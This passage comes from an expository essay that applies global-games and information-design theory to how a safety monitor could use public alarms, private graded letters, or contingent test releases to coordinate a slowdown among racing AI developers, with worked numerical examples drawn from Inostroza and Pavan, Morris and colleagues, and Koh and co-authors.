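The forecast is a pass or a fail. In the slowdown version, a "pass" means that the slowdown will take hold, not that an AI system is safe. The construction above publishes the forecast along with the original message, and Inostroza and Pavan ask when the monitor can publish the forecast alone.

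It can do so if the players' readings satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that the higher of any two readings is relatively more likely in the higher of any two states. In symbols, *p*(*x*″|θ″) *p*(*x*′|θ′) ≥ *p*(*x*″|θ′) *p*(*x*′|θ″) whenever *x*″ exceeds *x*′ and θ″ exceeds θ′, where *p*(*x*|θ) is the probability density of reading *x* in state θ. Normally distributed errors satisfy this property. Under it, a player with a higher reading is more optimistic than one with a lower reading, and no public announcement can reverse this order.

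Because the order never changes, the worst response is always a cut-off, with players slowing above some reading and racing below it. To confirm that a message guarantees a slowdown, the monitor need only check that the marginal player at each possible cut-off expects to gain by slowing. Suppose the marginal player at some cut-off expects to gain 0.1 after one message and 0.3 after another. If this player hears only that one of the two was sent, its expected gain is a weighted average of the two gains, which is still positive. The monitor can therefore merge all the messages that accompany a pass and preserve the guarantee.

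An example by Inostroza and Pavan shows how the argument fails when announcements can reverse the order. In it, θ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 2, and each player receives a low or a high reading. The chance of a low reading is two thirds if θ lies between 0 and 1/3, between 2/3 and 5/6, between 1 and 7/6, or between 4/3 and 5/3, and one third for all other values of θ above 0. Here *c* is 0.52, though any value between 1/2 and 8/15 works.

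Suppose the monitor passes every θ above 0. After a pass, players with either reading think θ is equally likely to be above or below 1. A player who expects all the others to race expects the slowdown to succeed only if θ is above 1. The probability of that is one half, which is below 0.52, so the player races. Everyone racing is therefore an equilibrium after a pass. No other test with only two grades can save the slowdown at every θ above 0 either.

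Now suppose the monitor adds one word to the pass: "middle" if θ is between 5/6 and 7/6, and "extreme" if θ is any other value above 0.

| Message with the pass | Players who slow even if all others race | Players who slow because the first group does |
|---|---|---|
| "Extreme" | Those with a high reading, who put the chance that θ is above 1 at 8/15, or about 0.533 | Those with a low reading, who put the chance of success at 11/15 or more, because the first group is large enough whenever θ is above 1/3 |
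| "Middle" | Those with a low reading, who put the chance that θ is above 1 at 2/3 | Those with a high reading, who are sure of success, because the first group is at least a third of all players and a sixth would be enough |

Everyone slows after either message, so the slowdown takes hold for every θ above 0. Merging the messages into a single "pass" would remove this guarantee, even though both lead to the same action. Separate messages work because they change which players are more optimistic. After "extreme", players with high readings have the stronger reason to slow, and after "middle", players with low readings do. If the messages are merged, neither group is confident enough to slow alone, so the chain of reasoning that leads everyone to slow never starts.

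### Why the best test can fail a stronger case and pass a weaker one

Goldstein and Huang's policy maker passes every case above some cut-off and fails the rest. Inostroza and Pavan show that this is sometimes not the best rule, even in Goldstein and Huang's own setting. Suppose players' errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. With *c* at 0.6, the formula for the best single cut-off gives 0.52. The player who prevents the monitor from going lower has a reading of 0.62. It already knows that θ is above 0.52, so the grades the monitor gives to cases well below that don't affect its decision.

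The monitor can use this indifference. Applying their conditions to these numbers, I find that a test that passes every θ between 0.46 and 0.49 and every θ above 0.53 also guarantees that everyone slows after a pass. The monitor gives up the range from 0.52 to 0.53 and gains a lower band three times as wide. If θ is 0.46, about a third of the players have readings below 0.43, so after a pass they know that θ is in the lower band. They slow anyway, because they know that others, who have higher readings, cannot rule out that θ is above 0.53.

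When the errors are small but vary continuously, the best deterministic tests alternate many times between pass and fail below the threshold that would apply without a monitor. If the test passed a wide range of θ below that threshold, most players would have readings well inside the range and would expect others to as well. Each would then be nearly sure that θ was too low for anyone to slow alone, and racing would again be a rational response. Passing only narrow, separate bands of θ keeps players from settling on a common view of it.

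Inostroza and Pavan also give conditions under which a single cut-off is best. The marginal player must not be able to rule out the hopeless cases on its own, and the monitor's benefit from success must rise fast enough with θ. A monitor of AI could meet the second condition if θ rises with danger, because stopping a more dangerous race is worth more. If the monitor values all successes equally, the gaps can help, but they would be awkward to defend. The monitor would have to explain why it was failing a slowdown that needs fewer participants than one it would have passed.

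### One public alarm in the running example

In the running example, the two developers have no evidence of their own, so a public message leaves them with identical beliefs. If slowing is then worse than racing when the rival races, it is an equilibrium for both to race. A public alarm therefore makes slowing the only equilibrium if and only if slowing is the better choice even against a rival that races.

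If the alarm always sounds in the high state, and sounds in the middle state with probability *q*, the gain from slowing against a racing rival, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.6*q*, or 0.2 − 1.8*q*. This is positive only if *q* is below one ninth, so the alarm can guarantee a slowdown with a probability of just under 0.1 + 0.6/9, or 1/6. Using several different alarms would not raise this probability, because they would have to share the same 0.1 probability of the high state. Sounding the alarm in the low state would lower it, because slowing alone loses 7 there, compared with 3 in the middle state.

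A guarantee of nearly 1/6 is better than the 0.1 from publishing the exact state, but far short of the 0.7 that the wide alarm permits. The public alarm cannot exploit a chain of reasoning between the developers, because neither can think that the other knows more than it does. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) shows that public signals are strictly worse than the best private signals the monitor can send in a regime-change game whose players likewise have no private evidence of their own.

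The guaranteed probability of a slowdown rises if the developers have private evidence. Suppose each developer runs a private safety test that gives a bad result with probability 0.9 if the danger is high and 0.5 in the middle state, and the two tests are independent given the state. Suppose also that the public alarm now sounds just under one fifth of the time in the middle state. After an alarm, a developer with a bad result puts the chance of high danger at just over 0.6, so slowing is slightly better than racing even if its rival races. A developer with a mild result puts that chance at only one in seven. But its rival may well have had a bad result, so it expects to gain about 0.24 by slowing even if the rival slows only after a bad result. Both developers therefore slow after every alarm, and the guaranteed probability of a slowdown rises to nearly 0.22.

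Private evidence only hindered the regulator when there was a single depositor. With several players and worst-case selection, some private evidence helps the monitor, because it makes one player confident enough to slow alone and gives the other a reason to rely on that player. But too much of it hurts the monitor. If both tests were perfect, both developers would know the state, and the guarantee would drop back to 0.1.

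### What the verdict takes for granted

The theorems about pass/fail tests and cut-offs assume a continuum of players, but there are only a few leading AI developers. One large developer might decide by itself whether a slowdown takes hold, and would know it. Inostroza and Pavan report that their result about leading everyone to the same action also holds for a finite number of players with different payoffs, provided the monitor knows enough to predict whether each player would gain by slowing under the worst response. They only conjecture that the pass/fail and cut-off results hold when players' errors are correlated given θ. Developers' errors seem likely to be correlated, because developers read the same research and test similar systems.

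The monitor must also know how accurate the players' private information is. Suppose it believes the errors in that information have a standard deviation of 0.2 and sets its cut-off at 0.31, but the true standard deviation is 0.1. In the worst equilibrium, the slowdown then fails for nearly every θ up to 0.6, so this small misjudgement removes almost all the gain from making an announcement. The monitor could guard against this by choosing a higher cut-off than it thinks necessary and accepting a smaller gain.

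In some fields, researchers can estimate the accuracy of private information from past events. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) turns the regime-change game into a statistical model of coups d'état, and one version estimates how well informed the players were. There is no comparable record of attempts to slow AI development.

Players also see public information other than the verdict. The equation that gave a threshold of exactly *c* relied on players having no common starting view of θ. In slides titled *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) list the criticism that a unique equilibrium depends on how precise private signals are relative to public ones. Public information that the players generate, such as market prices, can bring back multiple equilibria. For AI developers, published benchmark scores and product launches might have this effect,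 so the monitor would have to take them into account when designing its verdict.

The monitor must also be able to judge θ, which depends partly on politics and on what the remaining racers would do. Inostroza and Pavan show that a policy maker who sees only part of what determines success can still lead everyone to the same action, so long as the policy maker's interests do not diverge too far from the players'. Under such uncertainty, the monitor can pass a slowdown that then fails. All these results assume that the monitor keeps to its rule.

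All of these rules send everyone the same message. In an earlier version of their paper, Inostroza and Pavan (2019) attribute the gains from telling different players different things to "dividing-and-conquering" the market. With a public verdict, the monitor can use only the differences in belief that players already have.

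## Private signals that make each developer expect others to slow

A monitor can create such differences itself by sending each developer a private message. It can alarm one developer enough that it would slow even if its rival did not, and give the other good reason to think its rival is alarmed. The second developer then has reason to slow too, and the reasoning continues from there. In the running example, a rule built this way guarantees a slowdown with the full probability of 0.7, while the best public alarm guarantees one with probability less than 1/6. As with the public verdict, the application to AI developers is an inference, and the calculations for the running example are not published results.

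### How a small doubt spreads

The idea goes back to the electronic mail game, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989. In a version with the payoffs of the running example, the danger is either middle or low, and only developer A finds out which. If it is middle, A's computer emails the news to B's computer. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each developer sees only how many emails its own computer has sent.

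If A's computer has sent nothing, the danger is low and A races. If B's has sent nothing, the danger is almost certainly low, so B races too. Suppose A's computer has sent one email and received no confirmation. Either A's email or B's reply got lost. B's reply could get lost only if A's email had arrived, so A's email is slightly more likely to be the one lost, at about 50.3 percent. If it was, B's computer has sent nothing and B races. A therefore thinks B is at most 49.7 percent likely to slow. In the middle state, A slows only if that probability is above 60 percent, so it races. If B's computer has sent one email, B reasons about A in the same way.

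The same argument applies however many emails arrive. After a hundred, each developer knows that the danger is middling, knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, yet racing is still the only equilibrium. If the news had been common knowledge, slowing would also have been an equilibrium.

In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2026) work through a similar chain for a different game. At each link, a player assigns probability 1/(2 − *ε*) to the other player's choice being already settled, where *ε* is the chance that the chain stops at any given step. This probability is always slightly above one half, so such a chain can spread a risk-dominant action.

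In the email example, the possibility of low danger started a chain of reasoning that spread racing, which is risk-dominant in the middle state. A small chance of high danger cannot spread slowing in the same way. A developer that is sure the danger is middling, and thinks its rival is equally likely to slow or race, expects half a point less from slowing than from racing, so the chain stops at the first step.

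In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris showed that no other arrangement of signals avoids this. As Morris and colleagues summarise the result, if the payoffs are those of one fixed game with high probability, then whatever the players' information, there is an equilibrium in which they play that game's risk-dominant equilibrium with high probability. Economists call such an equilibrium robust to incomplete information. For example, if the middle state had probability 0.99 and the high state 0.01, no signal rule could guarantee a slowdown with probability above 0.08. The monitor can do better only if high danger is likely enough to change what developers expect to gain at each link.

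### Choosing beliefs about beliefs

Mathevet, Perego and Taneva treat the monitor as choosing such chains directly. A player's belief hierarchy consists of its belief about the danger, its beliefs about the other players' beliefs, and so on. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could give the judge any spread of beliefs that averaged out to her starting belief. With several players, the monitor chooses a spread of hierarchies, which must average out in the same way and also be consistent with one another. For example, in the cases where B thinks it 70 percent likely that A has seen alarming evidence, A must have seen it 70 percent of the time.

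According to *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva were the first to connect worst-case design with concavification, the method that solves the prosecutor's problem. The designer works out how well it would do in the worst equilibrium from each possible starting point, then looks for the public announcement that splits the actual starting point into others with the best average result.

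Their application is an investment game with two identical investors and two states. The example from Morris and colleagues with costs of 7 and 8 is an asymmetric version. Setting both costs to 7.5 and keeping the returns of 3 and 9 makes the investors identical again. The table shows how likely good conditions must be before an investor wants to invest.

| What the investor expects of the other | Probability of good conditions needed |
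|---|---|
| The other certainly invests | 1/2 |
| The other is equally likely to invest or not | 2/3 |
| The other certainly does not invest | 5/6 |

A designer who trusts the investors can stay silent, because good conditions already have a probability of one half and both investing is an equilibrium. A designer who plans for the worst and speaks publicly has to raise that probability to just over 5/6, which is possible in at most 60 percent of cases, since 0.6 × 5/6 is one half. With private signals, the designer needs a probability only a little more than 2/3, which is possible in just under 75 percent of cases. The designer publicly reveals bad conditions slightly more than a quarter of the time and uses private signals for the rest. Morris and colleagues point out that the optimal signals of Mathevet, Perego and Taneva follow this principle, although the three did not describe them that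 way. Under those signals, both investors invest on the largest event on which joint investment is risk-dominant.

### Sequential obedience

Morris and colleagues extend the principle to any finite number of players with two actions each, provided that the actions are strategic complements and a dominance state exists. Their result covers a handful of developers, unlike the theorems about crowds of investors, but it is far from certain that the AI race has a dominance state.

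The monitor plans its signals as if it approached the players one at a time and asked each to slow, though they all choose at the same moment. The order may be random and may depend on the state, and no player knows its place in it. Each must be willing to slow even if only the players ahead of it do.

Let γ be a list of the players who slow, in order, and let ν(γ, θ) be the probability that the state is θ and the list is γ. Let *d*ᵢ(γ, θ) be what player *i* gains by slowing in state θ when the players ahead of it on the list slow and all others race. The plan satisfies sequential obedience if, for every player *i*,

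Σ ν(γ, θ) *d*ᵢ(γ, θ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states and all lists that include *i*. Ordinary obedience lets a player count on everyone else to follow their recommendations. Here it may count only on those who come before it.

An outcome gives the probability of each combination of choices in each state. Under the main theorem, some signal rule brings the smallest equilibrium as close as the monitor likes to a given outcome if and only if the outcome meets three conditions: its state probabilities match the true ones, it satisfies ordinary obedience, and it is sequentially obedient for some ordering of the players. All three conditions are linear in the probabilities, so the monitor can again find the best rule by linear programming.

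To see why sequential obedience is necessary, take any signal rule and suppose that every player starts by racing after every message. The players then take turns, each switching to slowing after any message for which slowing is now strictly better, given who has switched so far. Since slowing becomes more attractive as others join, nobody wants to switch back, and the process ends at the smallest equilibrium. For each combination of messages, the process also gives the order in which players switched. Every switch was worthwhile when only the earlier switchers were slowing, so each player's average gain over all its switches, which is the sum in the formula, is positive.

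Proving sufficiency requires building signals that reproduce the order, starting from the dominance state. If the inequality holds strictly and everyone slows with positive probability in the dominance state, the monitor can achieve the outcome exactly. If the sum in the inequality is zero, the monitor can only approximate it.

The theorem is about the smallest equilibrium, but a monitor can ensure a unique equilibrium without reducing how much developers slow. Morris and colleagues show that for any outcome the monitor can achieve in the smallest equilibrium, there is one with at least as much slowing that it can achieve in every equilibrium.

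### Numbered letters

In the running example, suppose the monitor wants both developers to slow in the high and middle states and orders them at random, with each equally likely to come first. A developer is then as likely to be asked before its rival slows as after. Its average gain from slowing is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 in the high state and (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5 in the middle state. Weighted by the probability of each state, these gains sum to 0.1 × 3.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.05. Because the sum is above zero, a signal rule exists that makes slowing the only equilibrium outcome in both states, which have a combined probability of 0.7.

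In a scheme that follows Morris and colleagues, the monitor can send both developers a letter with the word "low" if the danger is low, and both race. Otherwise the monitor draws a random number *m*, which is 0 with probability 0.02, 1 with probability 0.02 × 0.98, 2 with probability 0.02 × 0.98², and so on. It then tosses a coin to choose which developer gets a letter with the number *m* + 1, and the other's letter has *m* + 2.

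One exception starts the chain. In a few of the high-danger cases, with a total probability of 0.01, both letters carry the number 1. These cases use up some of the high danger that makes the sum positive, so their total probability must stay below 0.05/3.5, or 1/70.

A developer that receives the number 1 is either in a seed case or came first when *m* was 0. The seed cases have a probability of 0.01. The cases where it came first have a probability of 0.0009 with high danger and 0.006 with middle danger. The developer therefore thinks high danger is about 64 percent likely. Since 60 percent is enough for it to slow alone, it slows whatever its rival does.

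A developer that receives the number 2 either came second, in which case its rival has a 1, or came first, in which case its rival has a 3. The probability that its rival has a 1 is slightly above one half, as in the email game. The developer knows that a rival with a 1 slows, and it assumes the worst about a rival with a 3, namely that it races. The developer can't learn from its number whether the danger is high or middle, because the monitor chose *m* and the order without regard to that. It therefore thinks high danger only about 13 percent likely. Slowing then gains it about 2.39 if its rival slows and loses it about 2.35 if its rival races. The expected gain from slowing is about 0.05, so it slows.

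A developer with a 3 can now expect a rival with a 2 to slow, and the same calculation leads it to slow too. The argument repeats for every higher number, so the only equilibrium is for both developers to slow after every numbered letter. Only a developer with a 1 thinks high danger likely. A developer with any higher number slows because it thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to have a lower number, and because high danger is just probable enough to make slowing worth the risk at those odds.

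Morris and colleagues' example differs only in that the order is uneven, because one investor is more reluctant than the other. With more than two players, the seed must include cases in which all of them receive a 2, a 3 and so on, up to one fewer than the number of players.

### A rule with seven letters

The average value of *m* in this rule is 49, so a typical developer would need to follow about fifty steps to see why it should slow. Morris and colleagues note that their own construction would need far more signals than Mathevet, Perego and Taneva's game uses, and that nobody has worked out the smallest number for such games in general. In the running example, seven numbered letters are enough, with A receiving the odd numbers and B the even ones.

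| Danger | Probability | A's letter | B's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.100 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 0.066 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 0.210 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle | 0.139 | 3 | 4 |
| Middle | 0.092 | 5 | 4 |
| Middle | 0.061 | 5 | 6 |
| Middle | 0.032 | 7 | 6 |
| Low | 0.300 | "low" | "low" |

With letter 1, A thinks high danger is just over 60 percent likely and slows even if B does not. With letter 2, B knows that A has either letter 1 or letter 3. If B slows, it gains 5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.066 = 0.632 from the cases where A has letter 1 and slows, and loses at most 3 × 0.21 = 0.63 from the cases where A has letter 3. The gain is slightly larger, so B slows.

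With letter 3, A knows that the danger is middling and that B has letter 2 with a probability of 0.21/0.349, just over the 60 percent A needs to slow. The same holds for letters 4 and 5. With letter 6, B thinks it 66 percent likely that A has letter 5, and with letter 7, A is certain that B has letter 6. So every numbered letter leads to slowing, and the monitor again guarantees the full 0.7.

Both rules achieve the same result. Under the seven-letter rule, a developer may know that the danger is middle and still have reason to slow, because it cannot rule out that its rival has a more alarming letter. The random-number rule prevents everyone from telling high danger from middle danger, and it requires many more steps of reasoning.

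### What high danger can pay for

In the running example, each unit of probability of high danger adds 3.5 to the sum and each unit of middle danger subtracts 0.5, so one unit of high danger can support seven of middle danger. If the high state had a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would contribute 0.175, and the monitor could cover at most 0.35 of probability in the middle state. The guaranteed probability of a slowdown would then be at most 0.4. Under a public alarm, a unit of high danger supports only two thirds of a unit of middle danger.

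A monitor that also wanted slowing in the low-danger state would have only 0.05 of the budget left. Slowing in that state uses 5.5 per unit, so 0.05 would cover less than 0.01 of a unit. The guarantee would rise to about 0.709 at best.

Morris and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation for games with a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each combination of choices in each state. Whenever one player switches, Φ changes by exactly that player's gain. Setting Φ to 0 when both developers race gives the following values in the running example.

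| State | One developer slows | Both slow |
|---|---|---|
| High danger | 2 | 7 |
| Middle danger | −3 | −1 |
| Low danger | −7 | −11 |

The potential Φ is convex if, whenever *n* of *N* players slow, Φ is at most *n*/*N* times its value when all of them slow. This always holds when the players are identical. In a game with a convex potential, a plan in which either all players slow or none do is sequentially obedient exactly when the average of Φ over the cases in which all slow is at least zero. For the high and middle states, 0.1 × 7 − 0.6 × 1 gives 0.1, which is twice the earlier sum because it adds both developers' gains.

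Their second theorem states that if the potential is convex, a monitor that plans for the worst has an optimal rule under which all players take the same action. The rule has everyone slow in every state in which Φ is positive when all slow. It then adds states in which Φ is negative, starting with those where the loss of potential is smallest relative to the benefit, until the average Φ over the included states reaches zero. The theorem also requires that the monitor not value a partial slowdown too highly compared with a full one. This holds for a monitor that values the number of players who slow, and for one that cares only whether all of them do.

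The same potential also applies to the wide public alarm, which did not guarantee that the developers would slow. Morris and Ui extend the idea of robustness to games in which players are already uncertain about the state. They show that if a supermodular game has a single potential-maximising equilibrium, every game with nearly the same beliefs has an equilibrium close to it, provided players can coordinate on outside hints that reveal nothing about the state to any one of them. After the wide alarm, both developers slowing is the potential-maximising equilibrium, so small private doubts that the monitor doesn't know about cannot eliminate it. Such doubts can eliminate racing. The numbered letters do so, and with a small enough seed and a small enough chance that *m* is 0, they create beliefs very close to those after the alarm.

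### When developers differ

It is less obvious that the best plan for the worst case should lead everyone to the same action when players differ. In the example with costs of 7 and 8, the scheme with an expected 19/10 investors treats the two players differently, but in the best plan for the worst case, with an expected 3/2 investors, either both invest or neither does. If one invested alone, the designer would lose the support that its investment could give to the other.

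The difference in cost affects the order instead. Both invest whenever conditions are good and half the time when they are bad, and the investor with the lower cost comes first twice as often as the other. Both sums in the formula then equal zero, so the designer can approach 3/2 but not reach it. With public signals, it can only approach 9/7, or about 1.29.

If developers lose different amounts by slowing, the analogous advice is to build the chain so that the more willing developer is more often the one that slows without relying on its rival. In the investment example, though, the potential stays convex as long as the investors' costs differ by no more than 3, the amount an investor gets back when its partner joins. If the difference is larger, the theorem no longer guarantees that an all-or-nothing plan is best. This might be the case for a leading company with a great deal to lose and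 a laggard with little.

### Local obfuscation

Private signals can do even more in a regime-change game. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* finds an optimal rule for a crowd of players who have no evidence of their own. In the slowdown version, success needs a share 1 − θ of players to slow, and *c* is again 0.6. In this example, θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.1, so it has a 9 percent chance of exceeding 1.

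If θ exceeds 1, every player receives letter 1. If θ is between about 0.63 and 1, the monitor sends the matching letter, 2, to a randomly chosen share θ of the players and letter 1 to the rest, as though θ were slightly higher than it is. If θ is between 0.27 and 0.63, a share θ receive letter 3 and the others letter 2. The pattern continues down to a cut-off of about 0.11, below which the monitor tells everyone to race. The paper calls this local obfuscation because a player is never misled by more than one band.

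The monitor sets the first edge at 0.63 so that a player with letter 1 thinks it 60 percent likely that θ exceeds 1. That player slows even if everyone else races. When θ is between 0.63 and 1, these players make up a share 1 − θ, which is exactly enough for the slowdown to succeed. A player with letter 2 knows that θ is either in that band, where success is assured, or in the band below, where it is not. The monitor sets the next edge at 0.27 so that this player also thinks success is 60 percent likely. Once this second band is safe, it supports the next one in the same way.

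The next table shows how the guarantee grows with the number of numbered letters, in addition to the one that tells players to race.

| Signal rule | Slowdown takes hold if θ is above | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best public alarm | 0.93 | 15% |
| One numbered letter | 0.63 | 42% |
| Two numbered letters | 0.27 | 75% |
| Three numbered letters | 0.13 | 88% |
| No limit on letters | 0.11 | 90% |

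Public signals do worse than private ones because the monitor has to convince more people. When θ is 0.8, a fifth of the players are enough for success. With private letters, the monitor can convince that fifth directly that θ may well exceed 1, and the other players then rely on that fifth. With a public alarm, nobody can rely on someone who knows more, so the monitor has to convince every player, which uses up five times as much of the limited probability that θ exceeds 1.

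As the chance that θ exceeds 1 shrinks to nothing, the range of θ in which a public alarm can secure a slowdown does too, while private letters still secure one for every θ above 0.2. This doesn't contradict Kajii and Morris. When θ is above 0.6, a player that considers every share of slowers equally likely already prefers to slow, so even a tiny chance that θ exceeds 1 is enough to secure a slowdown in those states, which can then support slowing at lower values of θ. The running example has no such state apart from high danger itself, so its guarantee shrinks along with the probability of high danger.

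If players were willing to slow at slightly less than even odds, private letters would secure the slowdown at every θ in this limiting case. The monitor would never have to call off a slowdown that it could have saved, so it would have no reason to break its rule. Public rules with a cut-off usually do give the monitor such a reason.

When the number of letters is limited, local obfuscation is the only optimal rule unless some rule secures every state. But it then leaves a range of θ in which the players split. With three numbered letters and θ between 0.13 and 0.27, for example, a share 1 − θ of the players slow and the rest race. The slowdown still takes hold, but this falls short if the monitor wants every developer to slow.

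*Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2022) comes arbitrarily close to the same cut-off with a simpler design. The monitor publicly announces whether θ is above the cut-off. If it is, the monitor draws a random number, from a top range when θ is so high that each player would slow even if no one else did, and from a lower range otherwise. Each player sees this number with a small private error.

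Slowing then spreads down from the highest readings, as in van Damme and Carlsson's global games. Unlike in those games, the announcement has already ruled out the worst cases, and players within the lower range learn nothing more about θ from their numbers. They all face the same average payoffs, under which slowing is the better choice for a player who thinks every possible share of players slowing is equally likely. The design depends only on the cut-off, not on other details of the payoffs.

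Private letters do not strictly deceive anyone, because the players know the rule, and a player with letter 1 knows that θ may be lower than the letter suggests. But the paper on local obfuscation was written with autocrats in mind, who send citizens slightly different messages to keep them from revolting together. A safety institute that graded its warnings this way might struggle to explain to a parliament why two companies received different accounts of the same test.

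### What developers already know

These rules also assume that the players learn about the state only from the monitor and do not share their letters with each other. Leading AI developers test their own systems, so the monitor would probably have less control than the theorems imply.

Suppose that in the running example A's own tests always reveal the state, while B depends on the monitor. In the high state, A slows whatever B does. In the middle state, A slows only if it thinks B is at least 60 percent likely to slow, so the monitor must place B ahead of A in at least 60 percent of the middle-danger cases it covers. B loses 3 in those cases and gains 2 in the other 40 percent, for an average loss of 1. In the high state B gains 5, because A is sure to slow. That state has probability 0.1, so it adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to B's expected payoff, which offsets B's average loss over middle-danger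 cases with a total probability of 0.5. The guaranteed probability of a slowdown therefore falls from 0.7 to just under 0.6.

One well-informed developer therefore costs the monitor relatively little, compared with the drop to 0.1 when both know the state.

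## Speaking publicly only when a slowdown falters

Private letters guarantee the full 0.7 in the running example only if neither developer learns what the other's letter says. If developers can watch each other and change course over time, a monitor may do as well with public statements alone, and may rarely have to make one. Andrew Koh, Sivakorn Sanguanmoo and Kei Uzui develop this idea in *Informational Puts*, a working paper that first appeared in 2024 (Koh, 2025). The monitor in their model stays silent while players choose the action it favours, and releases evidence if they begin to lose confidence. The title compares this to a put option, which protects its holder against a falling price. The application to AI and the calculations for the running example are again inferences, not published results.

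### Players who can change their minds

The model has a very large number of players, each of whom can switch between slowing and racing only when their personal clock ticks, which happens at random moments. Everyone sees what share of players are slowing and hears the same public news. The game is supermodular and has at least one dominance state.

To fit the running example to this model, suppose there are many small developers who have ruled out low danger and don't discount the future. Each developer's gain from slowing rises steadily with the share of others who slow, from −3 to +2 in the middle state and from +2 to +5 in the high state. When its clock ticks, a developer has to estimate the average share of others who will be slowing until its next tick. If everyone is slowing now and all the others leave at their first opportunity, that average is one half. The gain from slowing is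 then 3.5 in the high state and −0.5 in the middle state, so the developer breaks even when the probability of the high state is 12.5 percent. Above that level, a complete slowdown holds even if each developer expects all the others to leave. Below it, the slowdown can unravel just because developers fear that others will leave.

### Why the promise removes the racing equilibrium

Suppose every developer is slowing and the probability of high danger is 12 percent. A developer that expects all the others to stop slowing would lose slightly by continuing, so it stops too. The monitor promises to run a test and publish the result if the share of developers slowing falls a tenth of a percentage point short of its target. The result will be alarming six times in seven, raising the probability of high danger to 13 percent, and otherwise reassuring, lowering it to 6 percent. The average is still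 12 percent, as Bayesian updating requires.

A developer that expects the others to leave must now take the test into account, because the first few departures will trigger it. After an alarming result, the probability is far enough above 12.5 percent to make slowing the better choice whatever others do, even with some developers already gone. The remaining developers therefore stay, and those who left return when their clocks tick. Even if a developer assumes that everyone races after a reassuring result, it expects to gain about 2 on average by slowing. Every developer can work this out, so nobody leaves and the monitor never runs the test.

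When the probability is 11 percent, one alarming result is not enough to make slowing the better choice whatever others do. But it raises the probability to 12 percent, where the promise already gives developers reason to slow. The monitor can therefore extend the promise to lower probabilities one step at a time.

| Probability of high danger when developers begin to leave | After an alarming result | After a reassuring result | Chance of an alarming result |
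|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 13% | 6% | 86% |
| 11% | 12% | 5.5% | 85% |
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 83% |

The steps get smaller as the probability approaches zero, but the chain covers every probability above zero. Any chance of high danger, however small, is enough to protect a slowdown once it is complete.

The releases are asymmetric because each is likely to raise the probability of high danger a little but has a small chance of lowering it a lot. They are inconclusive because even a reassuring result leaves some chance of high danger. A test whose reassuring result ruled out high danger would deter departures slightly better, since it would give an alarming result 92 percent of the time when the probability is 12 percent. But a reassuring result would fix the probability at zero, and no later evidence could raise it again. Racing would then be an equilibrium that the monitor could not remove.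 If developers began to leave, the monitor might prefer not to run such a test, and developers who foresaw this would doubt its promise to run it.

After an inconclusive test, the monitor can protect the slowdown either way, because even at 6 percent it can make the same kind of promise. The promise works like deposit insurance, which protects savers against a run by other savers and seldom has to pay out. It protects developers from being left to slow down alone, and it does not punish anyone for racing. Koh and his co-authors contrast this with the usual view that policymakers must say something substantial to move a market to a better equilibrium. The standard example is the promise by Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes".

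### Starting from a race

The promise has to do more when everyone starts out racing, and AI developers are racing now. The first developer to slow bears the disadvantage almost alone until the others get a chance to switch. Even if they all switch to slowing as soon as they can, the first expects only half of them on average to be slowing before its own next chance to switch. The favourable equilibrium therefore exists only if the probability of high danger is at least one in eight. This threshold falls quickly as others join. A probability of 6.4 percent is enough when a tenth of developers are already slowing, and any positive probability is enough when a fifth are.

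When everyone is racing and there has been no news, the average gain for the first player to slow is well below zero because of the low-danger state. Koh and his co-authors show that a monitor must then speak at once, with a precise announcement that makes slowing just worthwhile as often as possible. If some players are still slowing, delay makes things worse, because as they stop slowing, they raise the probability that the announcement has to reach.

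The wide alarm is nearly the best announcement here. It raises the probability of high danger to one in seven, just above one in eight. Combined with the promise, it makes every developer slow as soon as its clock allows, so the guaranteed probability of a slowdown is 0.7, compared with less than 1/6 for any public message in the one-shot game. No public rule could achieve more than about 0.709, even if the monitor could choose the equilibrium. The numbered letters have the same limit, because with them, too, a developer expects its rival to be ahead about half the time.

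The margin is thin, though. A developer considering whether to slow first gains only about 0.07 if all the others follow, and loses about 2.3 if a reassuring result sends them all back to racing. The test must therefore come out alarming at least 97 percent of the time. If a reassuring result moves the probability halfway back to one in eight, an alarming result can raise it by less than 0.03 percentage points. No existing test of dangerous capabilities is nearly that precise.

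The monitor also could not replace these small steps with one dramatic release. Without the chain, the probability of high danger would have to exceed 60 percent before a developer would slow down while everyone else raced. That probability starts at one in seven, so honest evidence can raise it above 60 percent at most about 24 percent of the time.

### Two results and their assumptions

The first main result is that dynamic public information can make the equilibrium with the most slowing the only one. Koh and his co-authors say this closes the "multiplicity gap" between what a designer can achieve in the best equilibrium and in the worst. The gap closes only within the dynamic game, where even the best equilibrium may produce just modest slowing when everyone starts out racing.

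The second result is that the policy is sequentially optimal, meaning that the monitor never gains by departing from it, even after players have done something unexpected. The monitor therefore doesn't need to commit to future releases, whereas Goldstein and Huang's policy maker must promise to abandon some regimes that it could still save. Players must still trust that each test's result is reported honestly. If slowing is not already a losing choice at the outset, the monitor can in principle do without that trust too and simply talk. But there is then always another equilibrium in which players ignore what it says, so talk alone suits a monitor that worries about players failing to coordinate but not about them ignoring it.

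Both results depend on the clocks that limit when players can switch. If every player could switch at any moment, all of them could start racing at once, and no later release could prevent it. The delays need not take a particular form and can be very short, as long as the monitor can respond to the first departures before the rest follow. The monitor has to see what share of players are slowing, but not who they are.

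Other assumptions are easier to relax. In the original model, the monitor is the only source of information. According to Koh's newer summary, the monitor can add the policy on top of whatever players learn for themselves, and the policy will still select the best outcome that their reasoning allows. The main theorem also assumes that all players have the same payoffs. The three researchers expect differences between players to make a unique outcome easier to achieve, but they do not prove it.

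### Warning before a run builds
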